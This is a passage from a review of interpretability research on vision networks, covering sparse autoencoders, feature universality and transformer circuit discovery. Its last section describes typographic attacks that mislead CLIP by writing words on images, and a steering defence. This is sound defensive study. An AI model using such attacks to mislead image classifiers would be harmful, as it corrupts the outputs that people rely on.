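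The dictionaries also split some neurons with mixed meanings. One double-curve neuron separated mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger α. As α rose, that feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. In the second layer, a neuron that the OpenAI group could not categorise separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

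These results weaken the coverage figures. Curve detectors were the best-studied family in the network, yet the list of curve neurons was still incomplete. A researcher could also describe every neuron in a layer and still miss features that exist only as combinations of neurons. Gorton thought these examples were representative but did not test this systematically. Bozoukov, who worked on the middle layers, concluded that much work remained to understand InceptionV1 on a larger scale.

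A later analysis of the same trained network questions whether separate curve detectors are the right units at all. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, grouped the directions of a dictionary into blocks, so that one feature could vary along several dimensions. A single block of 16 dimensions responded to curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through an angle θ, the block's contribution m(θ) traced a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves:

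m(θ) = m₀ + Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ)

The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all 360 degrees. The second repeats after half a turn, so it records the angle of a curve but not which way the curve bulges. The third repeats after 120 degrees.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the curve neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous structure. This is compatible with the original circuit. Neurons with overlapping, bell-shaped responses would also produce a loop as a curve rotates, and the weights to the next layer still start from individual neurons. But their conclusion makes coverage harder to define, because the same knowledge could count as ten neurons, a longer list of dictionary features or a single loop.

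### What the dictionaries leave out

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. The usual measure of its accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained dictionaries on the last layers of six vision transformers and obtained R² values from 0.71 to 0.90. The dictionaries therefore failed to capture between 10% and 29% of the variation.

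Whether the missing part matters depends on the task. Fel and colleagues made the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, progressively coarser. Classification performance hardly dropped until R² fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. Three of the six dictionaries that Colin and colleagues trained have an R² below 0.8.

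The comparison is rough, since one network's tolerance may not apply to another. Coarsening also blurs everything a little, while a dictionary may omit a rare feature entirely. That omission would barely change R², but it could ruin the explanation of any circuit that uses the feature.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The contents of a dictionary also depend on chance. Researchers have measured this by retraining a dictionary on the same network with a different random seed. They usually compare the two dictionaries' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

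In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when trained with different random seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

The same problem occurs in vision networks. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported a similarity of only about 0.5 between dictionaries for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Colin and colleagues trained a second dictionary for each of their six networks and counted a feature as stable if its best match had a similarity above 0.5. By this lenient standard, 50% to 84% of the features were stable.

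As a remedy, *Archetypal SAE* also proposed restricting each dictionary direction to a blend of representative data points. Dictionaries from separate runs then agreed much better. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, pointed out that the runs had all started from the same dictionary, so their final agreement was not evidence that training had made them converge.

They tested this on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits. The average distance between two ordinary dictionaries was 0.433 after random starts and 0.068 after a shared start. With the proposed restriction and a shared start, it was 0.243. The shared start was enough to produce the agreement, and the restriction reduced it. The test was small, with a single image class and no search for better settings.

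To see which features change between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. They counted a feature as reappearing if it had a match in another run with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features returned in nearly every run and a smaller group returned in almost none. Removing stable features from the reconstruction did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones.

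The unstable features spanned much the same region of activation space in different runs, so they were not pure noise. Each run seems to have divided that region differently, much as positions on a map can be described using axes drawn at any angle. The continuous loop for curves could cause a similar problem in vision, because a loop has no natural points at which to divide it into separate detectors.

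There is also evidence that some features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of increasing size on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. They argue that larger dictionaries keep the most common features and add rarer ones.

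None of these studies retrained dictionaries on InceptionV1, so they do not show how many of Gorton's additional curve detectors would reappear in a dictionary trained with another seed. A feature that did reappear could be more safely treated as part of a circuit than one that appeared only once.

### Hand-picked cases and random samples

Better dictionaries would still not show how common readable circuits are, because researchers chose which circuits to explain.

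A random sample could. As an illustration, suppose someone draws 60 neurons at random from InceptionV1 and manages to explain them all. If a share p of the network's neurons had no explanation, the probability of drawing none of those would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰

For p = 0.05, this is about 0.046. If much more than 5% of the neurons lacked an explanation, some of them would probably have shown up in the sample. The researcher could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the neurons, or 500 out of 10,000, lack an explanation.

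Sixty hand-picked neurons provide no such limit. If researchers understood only 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons, they could still present 60 successes by choosing from those 3,000. If they drew 60 neurons at random instead, the probability that they understood all of them would be 0.3⁶⁰, or less than 1 in 10³¹.

Random sampling is also limited because it gives every neuron equal weight. If a small number of neurons had most of the influence on the labels, explaining 95% of neurons might still leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

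### Testing people on random units

The closest thing to such a sample comes from psychology experiments. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) drew 84 units at random from each of nine networks. Most of the units were neurons in convolutional networks. For each unit, participants saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

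With photographs as the examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters, in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), to 89 million, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. Networks with more parameters or more training images were not easier to interpret, and none was easier than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

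The 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most extreme in the collection. A slightly harder version used photographs from around the top and bottom 1% of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply for the two networks tested this way, and people shown feature visualisations as examples did little better than chance. What activates a unit most is therefore a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour, which is what a circuit has to explain.

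Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) put the number of units in GoogLeNet at about 7,000, and testing them all with human participants would have cost around 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares images for similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the best that the noise in the human data allowed.

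The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored near chance. Wider layers scored higher, as expected if a shortage of neurons causes superposition. In a first exploratory comparison, sparse autoencoders did not systematically improve scores.

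GoogLeNet's first place makes InceptionV1 a favourable case, so even a complete explanation of its circuits would be weak evidence that researchers could explain a more accurate network as easily.

Colin and colleagues later found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could often succeed by elimination, since knowing what a unit ignores may be enough to rule out one photograph. The transformer came out ahead of ResNet-50 when measured against these baselines instead of 50%, reversing the original order. The automated score is based on the same task, so its ranking may have the same flaw.

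In the replacement tests, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to appear, or described the feature in their own words, so they could not succeed by eliminating a wrong photograph. The tests used dictionary features from six vision transformers. These features were chosen because they mattered most to the label of some image, which partly answers the objection that random units may have little influence.

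The clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86, with chance at 50. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored highest. Four newer models of the same size, trained on larger and more general collections, scored between 71 and 80. Size may have helped a little, since the smaller of the two label-trained transformers scored 80. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, but with six networks the study could have detected only a very strong correlation.

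People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. Researchers who name features by looking at examples could easily make the same mistake.

### From single units to whole circuits

All of these tests concern single units, and a circuit explanation has to be right about every link. As an illustration, suppose that an explanation has ten links and that researchers understand each one with an independent probability of 0.95. The probability that they understand the whole chain is

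0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Errors may not be independent. If they always occurred in the same chains, the probability for the whole chain could be as high as 0.95, and if no two ever occurred in the same chain, it would be 0.50. With independent errors, each link would need a probability of about 0.995 for the whole chain to reach 0.95.

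## Do the same features and circuits form in other vision networks?

Most of the circuits described so far come from one trained copy of InceptionV1. To look for them in another network, researchers need a way to decide when two circuits are the same. They can't match neurons by number, because shuffling the neurons in a layer and moving their weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If someone retrained InceptionV1 from new random weights, there would be no reason to expect neuron 379 to be a curve detector again.

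### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five kinds of correspondence. Trott wrote the list for language models and took the idea from neurophysiologists, who compare nerve cells by their genes, function, timing and connections. The list applies equally well to vision networks:

- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
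- Position: they are at the same depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the whole network.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimum for saying that two mechanisms are alike. Different systems can do the same job in different ways, so Trott treats the other four as further evidence. Relations matter most for circuits, because two networks that correspond only in function share a feature but may compute it with different circuits.

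Trott also describes a trained network by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. Finding the same circuit after changing only the starting weights is therefore weaker evidence of universality than finding it after changing all three.

### High-low frequency detectors in four networks

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, are the best-documented case of a feature that forms in several networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each is a single neuron, not a combination of several. In each network the detectors together cover all 360 degrees, though their exact angles differ slightly. This is good evidence for a shared function, but it relies more on feature visualisations than the evidence for InceptionV1 does.

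The detectors also appear at similar depths, about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 and about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights. Moving its detectors by one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

The most valuable evidence is about the connections between features. The researchers factorised the weights leading to the high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, as they had for InceptionV1. In each network they found one factor for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite weights on the two sides of the detector. So the detectors in these networks have a similar arrangement of weights, as well as responding to similar patterns.

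That evidence covers only one step of the circuit, from the layer before the detectors to the detectors themselves. InceptionV1 is the only network in which the article traces how later neurons use the detectors to find the boundaries of objects. The article also doesn't compare development or configuration across networks. To test development, researchers would have to save copies of several networks during training and record when the detectors appear. To test configuration, they would have to compare the weights themselves after allowing for the arbitrary order of the neurons.

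### Why the first evidence was anecdotal

Olah and colleagues reported finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully. Their examples come from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a few low-level features form repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

Some of the networks were trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by scene instead of object. An AlexNet trained on Places contained candidate high-low frequency detectors for three directions. This change of training data is informative but not drastic, because photographs of places also have sharp foregrounds and blurred backgrounds. A detector for changes in frequency would therefore be useful for recognising both scenes and objects.

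Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically. A researcher who looks through hundreds of neurons for the one that most resembles a curve detector will always find a best candidate, even if the network has no curve detectors. A convincing survey would need a rule for what counts as a match and a list of the networks where the search failed.

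They also describe what better evidence would require. Researchers would first characterise several features thoroughly and show that those features, not just others that correlate with them, form in many networks. They would then find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. The evidence on frequency detectors meets part of the second requirement. For curve detectors, the published comparison between networks consists mostly of similar-looking pictures.

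### What changes when the same network is retrained

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had already compared features more systematically. They trained a slightly modified AlexNet four times on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%.

They then compared the neurons in matching layers. If Xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one network and Yⱼ is the activation of neuron j in another, their correlation is

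cᵢⱼ = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where E is the average over ImageNet's validation images and the positions in them, μ is a neuron's mean activation and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall together exactly. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, but many had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match above 0.5 |
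|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

These figures could exaggerate the difference between the networks. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might represent faces with six neurons and another with five, which would leave one neuron without a partner. Families of rotated detectors could cause a similar problem. Suppose that one network has a detector whose response to an edge at angle θ is cos θ, and another whose response is sin θ. A second network has a detector tuned halfway between them. Ignoring the ReLU, its response is

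cos(θ − 45°) ≈ 0.71 cos θ + 0.71 sin θ

Its correlation with either of the first network's detectors is only 0.71, yet the two together predict it exactly.

To look for such cases, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. On average, 4.7 neurons were enough for a reasonably good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons represent the same region of activation space in different networks, but individual neurons divide it differently. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds disagree in much the same way, although in that case only the analysis varies.

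In the third, fourth and fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The later layers may have computed different things, or the prediction method may have failed. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second layer, where most neurons had a match, but a circuit for something like dog heads would depend on later layers, where a researcher could not expect to find the same neurons in a retrained copy.

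### Comparing 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 existing models, so architecture, starting weights and training data often differed at once. The collection has 99 convolutional networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), 51 transformers and 12 models of other kinds. Instead of matching neurons, they compared how the models group photographs:

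1. They gave each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output.
2. They calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs, Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where zᵢ is the list of activations for photograph i and σ sets the scale. Identical activations give a similarity of 1, and very different ones give a similarity near 0.
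3. They approximated the whole table of similarities as S ≈ WWᵀ. The table W has a row for each photograph and 50 columns of non-negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, with high values for photographs that belong together, such as pictures of food or pictures with the same colour.
4. They paired the 50 dimensions of each model with the 50 dimensions of every other model, one to one, so that the total agreement was as high as possible.

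The universality of dimension k in model m is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

universality(m, k) = 1/(M − 1) · Σ cos²(w_{m,k}, w_{m′,π(k)})

Here M is the number of models, the sum runs over every other model m′, w is a column of W, and π(k) is the partner of dimension k. The squared cosine is 1 for proportional columns and 0 for columns with no photographs in common. Even unrelated columns of non-negative numbers agree a little, so Mahner and colleagues corrected the scores for the agreement that remained after they shuffled the photographs.

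The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the practical maximum. A middling score is also ambiguous, because a dimension could score 0.5 by matching perfectly in half the models and not at all in the rest, or by matching moderately well in all of them.

Most models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. The scores did not depend much on the choice of photographs. The models ranked in a similar order on a second collection, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles, with a correlation of 0.81. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement between networks comes from training.

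Mahner and colleagues then asked people to label 1,059 representative dimensions. For each dimension, participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values and decided whether they shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. People found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, and 80% of the most universal dimensions involved a shared concept. Median agreement between halves of the raters was only 0.57, but noise in the labels is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The more universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths in the models.

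However, model-specific dimensions, most of which people could not interpret, contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as universal ones did. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less accurately the others reproduced the table of similarities. This loss of accuracy had almost no correlation with universality (0.01 over all dimensions).

### Why readable features are a biased sample

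Given these results, a readable feature in one network is more likely than an unreadable one to have a counterpart in other networks, so researchers should not extrapolate from the features they can read to the whole network.

As an invented example, suppose that a network has 100 features. People can read 40 of them, and 90% of those recur in other networks. Of the 60 unreadable features, only 10% recur. A researcher who studied only the readable features would conclude that 90% of the network was universal. The true share would be

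0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

The OpenAI group chose curve detectors partly because they could understand and test them. Finding curve detectors in several networks is therefore weak evidence of how much those networks have in common.

The size of this bias in InceptionV1 is unknown. A dimension can contribute to the similarity structure without contributing to the label, and Mahner and colleagues did not measure each dimension's effect on labels. They also point out that their factorisation cannot recover features in superposition. Some of the dimensions that seemed unreadable and specific to one model could be mixtures of readable, shared features. If so, a method that could separate those features would find more agreement between models.

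### One dictionary for three networks

A universal sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find features that several networks share by training one dictionary on all of them. Researchers who train a separate sparse autoencoder on each network can only look for matches between the dictionaries afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision transformers. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images paired with text, and the third, which they call ViT, from ImageNet labels.

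Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks one network i at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images as a list of feature activations Z, keeping only the largest few for each image patch.
2. Each of the three decoders D⁽ʲ⁾ tries to reconstruct the activations A⁽ʲ⁾ of its own network from Z.
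3. The program adds up the errors, L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖, and adjusts the encoder and decoder of network i to reduce the total.

A feature therefore earns its place mainly by helping to reconstruct all three networks. The networks themselves do not change.

The dictionary could partly reconstruct each network's activations from those of either of the other two. The R² values for these reconstructions were positive, which means only that they were more accurate than always predicting the average activation. The values were lower than those for reconstructing a network's activations from its own.

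To find out which features the networks share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each one fired in each network. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's firings that come from network i, its firing entropy is

FE = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log 3

This score is 1 if the feature fires equally often in all three networks, about 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second group scored around 0.6. Very few scored below 0.2.

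A feature can fire equally often in all three networks without firing for the same images, so the researchers also measured how often all three activated it on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened in 50% to 80% of firings. The share declined gradually for less important features.

Some of the shared features responded to colours, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and curves. When the researchers optimised an image for each network to activate the curve feature, all three images contained curves, although DINOv2 responded more strongly to large ones. Features that fired only in DINOv2 responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted views, and the corners of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent descriptions of different views of the same image.

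Joint training favours shared features, so their number is a biased estimate of how much the networks have in common. The researchers compared the joint dictionary with ordinary dictionaries trained separately for each network. Only 38% of the joint features for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart in the separate dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The researchers concluded that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But two ordinary dictionaries trained on the same network with different seeds also contain different features. The researchers used random vectors as the baseline instead of a second ordinary dictionary, so their comparison can't show how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

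Thasarathan and colleagues also report that features which often fire in all three networks at once are more important for reconstruction. The correlation is 0.63, or 0.89 among the features that fire together most often. This seems to contradict the near-zero correlation in the 162-model comparison, probably because the measures of co-firing and importance both depend on how often a feature fires. A common feature has more chances to fire in all three networks at once, and its higher average activation raises its importance score. Mahner and colleagues' universality score does not count firings in this way, so their result is better evidence on whether shared features matter more.

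### The same representation from different circuits

Li, Mahner, Thasarathan and their colleagues all compared activations, so their results are about shared representations, meaning similar responses to images. None of them compared the weights that produce those responses, and networks with the same representation may compute it differently.

The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 provide a simple example. If t is a frequency detector's total before the ReLU, they obtain |t| by adding the outputs of the detectors for t and −t. A residual network, where a shortcut can carry t past the ReLU, could get the same result with a single detector:

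|t| = max(0, 2t) − t

The two outputs are identical for every image, so comparing activations at this point would show perfect agreement. But removing the detector for −t would damage the first network, and the second network has no corresponding detector to remove.

Different networks may recognise dog heads facing either way by different means. InceptionV1 seems to use separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, whereas Farzmahdi and colleagues traced AlexNet's similar responses to left and right views mostly to local features.

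Researchers have to check the connections again before applying a circuit explanation to another network. They have done this for one step of the two-factor circuit for high-low frequency detectors, and confirmed it in three other networks. They have not compared weights across convolutional networks in the same detail for the longer chain from edges to lines to curves.

### Does varied training data make features readable?

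Networks might share readable features because they learn from similarly varied images. Hilton and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of this idea in *Understanding RL Vision* after studying a convolutional network that learned by trial and error to play the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin in randomly generated levels.

The third of the network's five convolutional layers had features for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the weights to stop the network from detecting buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the network must also have had other ways to detect them that the edit didn't remove.

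The other layers were much harder to interpret. CoinRun varies the layout of objects between game levels, but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. The interpretable features were at the one level of abstraction where the game varied a lot. This led to the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network can memorise particular cases when its training has little variety, but a varied game forces it to detect the objects themselves. The "if" is not meant strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

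They tested the hypothesis by training new networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. For eight features of each network, two researchers independently judged whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the network's predictions made sense. The table averages the results over the two networks and, for the features, over the two researchers.

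| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so success on those levels did not indicate whether its features were readable. Performance on new levels was a better indicator, though it improved between 100 and 1,000 training levels without any increase in readable features.

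The overall trend is strong, but the researchers acknowledged flaws in the experiment. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven". Feature visualisation was also a problem for it, producing only shapeless clouds of colour beyond the network's first layer. If the hypothesis were right, retraining the network with randomly generated graphics should have helped, but it made no noticeable difference. The researchers suspected that simple visual shortcuts were still enough to solve the game, so the network had no need to use the extra variety.

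No one appears to have published a direct test since. Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks trained on hundreds of millions of images were no easier to interpret than those trained on ImageNet's million or so. The hypothesis could still hold if ImageNet is already varied enough that adding images makes no difference, as happened in CoinRun when the number of levels rose from 30,000 to 100,000. But the result gives no reason to expect larger training sets to make networks easier to interpret.

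The 162-model project provides some indirect evidence, because it found that universality tended to accompany interpretability. A separate comparison used four models that differed only in their training images. The model trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. However, the test photographs showed objects, which put the face model at a disadvantage.

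Mahner and colleagues also examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Dimensions were most universal in networks trained to classify objects or scenes, and least universal in the one trained to remove noise from images. Varied images are therefore not enough to make networks develop the same features, because the task affects which regularities are useful to detect.

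## Do vision transformers have circuits, and is there only one for each task?

Because networks can share features without sharing circuits, researchers have to examine a vision transformer's own connections. These are harder to read than InceptionV1's, so most recent studies use a program to search for circuits.

### How a vision transformer differs from InceptionV1

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 lists. Most of these networks add one more list, the class token, which does not come from any patch and collects information for the final label.

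Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between patches. For patch p, a head computes

head(p) = Σ_q A(p, q) · V x_q

where x_q is the list for patch q, V is a table of weights, and A(p, q) sets how much patch q contributes to patch p. V is the same for every photograph, but the network recalculates A(p, q) each time from the contents of the patches. Unlike InceptionV1's curve detectors, an attention head therefore has no fixed picture of where its inputs must lie.

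After the attention heads comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each patch separately. As in a residual network, each component adds its output to a running total, here called the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a shared memory. Across one layer, the total changes from r to

r + Σ_h a_h + m

where a_h is the output of head h and m is the output of the MLP. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this property to write the final class token as its starting value plus a separate contribution from each layer.

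Every component takes its input from the running total, so it can receive information from any earlier component, not just from the layer before. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 11,600 possible connections between its input, heads, MLPs and output. That is too many to test by hand for each kind of image, so researchers automated the search.

In most of this work, a circuit is a subset of these connections, or edges. An edge is much coarser than a weight between two features, because it carries several hundred numbers for every patch and the component at either end may do many different things.

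### Activation patching and faithfulness

Activation patching tests a component's causal role by replacing its activation with the value it has for another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs of the network. The clean run uses an input that contains the relevant information, the corrupted run uses a version without it, and the patched run combines activations from both. If a corrupted activation ruins the answer in an otherwise clean run, the network needed that component. If a clean activation restores the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, the component was enough to carry the information.

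Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, apply patching to single edges. Let x be the clean image and x̃ the corrupted one, and let r_u be the contribution of an earlier component u. A later component v then receives

Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. As an invented example, suppose that three earlier components contribute 5, 3 and 1 for a photograph of a zebra, and 0, 1 and 1 for the same scene without the zebra. If only the first edge is in the circuit, v receives 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 instead of 9.

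A circuit is faithful if the network performs almost as well when only the circuit's edges carry clean activations:

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

Here M is a measure of performance such as accuracy, E is the set of all edges, E_C is the circuit, and ε is the loss that the researchers will accept.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a version that also subtracts the performance that remains with nothing in the circuit:

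faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is a score such as the network's output for the correct class, C is the circuit, G is the full network and ∅ is an empty circuit. If the full network scores 12, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 10, faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. Applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so a low value is better.

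### How Vi-CD searches for a circuit

Żukowska and colleagues call their method Vi-CD. It adapts a search procedure developed for language models and finds a circuit for one class at a time:

1. Take 128 photographs of the class, such as zebras, that the network labels correctly.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each photograph by cutting out the animal and filling the gap with plausible background, a technique called inpainting.
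3. Run the network on both versions and store what every component contributes.
4. Take the edges one at a time. Replace what each edge carries with its value from the corrupted copy, and measure how far the score for "zebra" changes. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge out permanently.
5. Test the remaining edges by counting how often the network still answers "zebra" when all the other edges carry corrupted values.

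To save computation, the heads in each layer share a single point of input. For a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, this reduces the number of possible edges from about 11,600 to about 2,000.

Inpainting keeps the search focused on the object. An edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value for both versions of the image, so replacing it changes little and the search removes it. The circuit therefore never works alone, because the replaced edges still carry the savannah behind the zebra. Any help the network gets from the background is still available in the final test.

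The researchers applied Vi-CD to a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. In the ImageNet transformer, the circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with under 10% of the edges (fewer than about 200). They were about a tenth the size of equally accurate circuits from the best alternative method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients instead of testing each edge.

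However, the accuracy test uses photographs of only one class, so a zebra circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would get a perfect score. A further experiment partly addresses this. The researchers merged the circuits for two classes, and the merged circuit could tell photographs of the two apart without further training, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. But the ten classes in this experiment, which include churches, golf balls and parachutes, are easy to distinguish.

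Related classes had more similar circuits, as measured by the Jaccard index (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit was closest to the circuits for rifles. This suggests that the network uses some of the same connections to recognise similar things, although it doesn't show what those connections compute.

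### Switching off the circuit for written words

CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on a picture to change how the network labels it. Writing "orange" across a photograph of a dog may make CLIP label it "orange". Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuits responsible, using 13 words that worked well as attacks. They used the picture with the word as the clean input, because it contained the information they wanted to trace, and the unaltered photograph as the corrupted input.

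They then tried to block the effect of the word. For each component in the circuit, they calculated v, the average difference between its activations with and without text. When the network processed a new picture, they changed each activation h to

h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The number c measures how far h points in the direction of v, and α sets the strength of the intervention. With α = 1, the formula removes all of the activation in that direction.

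| Placement of the text | Attack success | After steering | Accuracy without text | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

The researchers chose the value of α that cut attack success by about 90%, so the size of that fall is not very informative. The better evidence is that the network lost little accuracy on ordinary photographs, except with the settings for text around the border. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit didn't reduce attack success until the network's performance had badly deteriorated.

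A second experiment separated the circuit from random edges less clearly. It measured how often the network matched a harmless image with a caption containing an inserted dangerous word. Steering the circuits for weapons reduced this from 11.7% to about 5%, but steering random edges also reduced it, to about 9%. Some of the reduction therefore came simply from disturbing the network.

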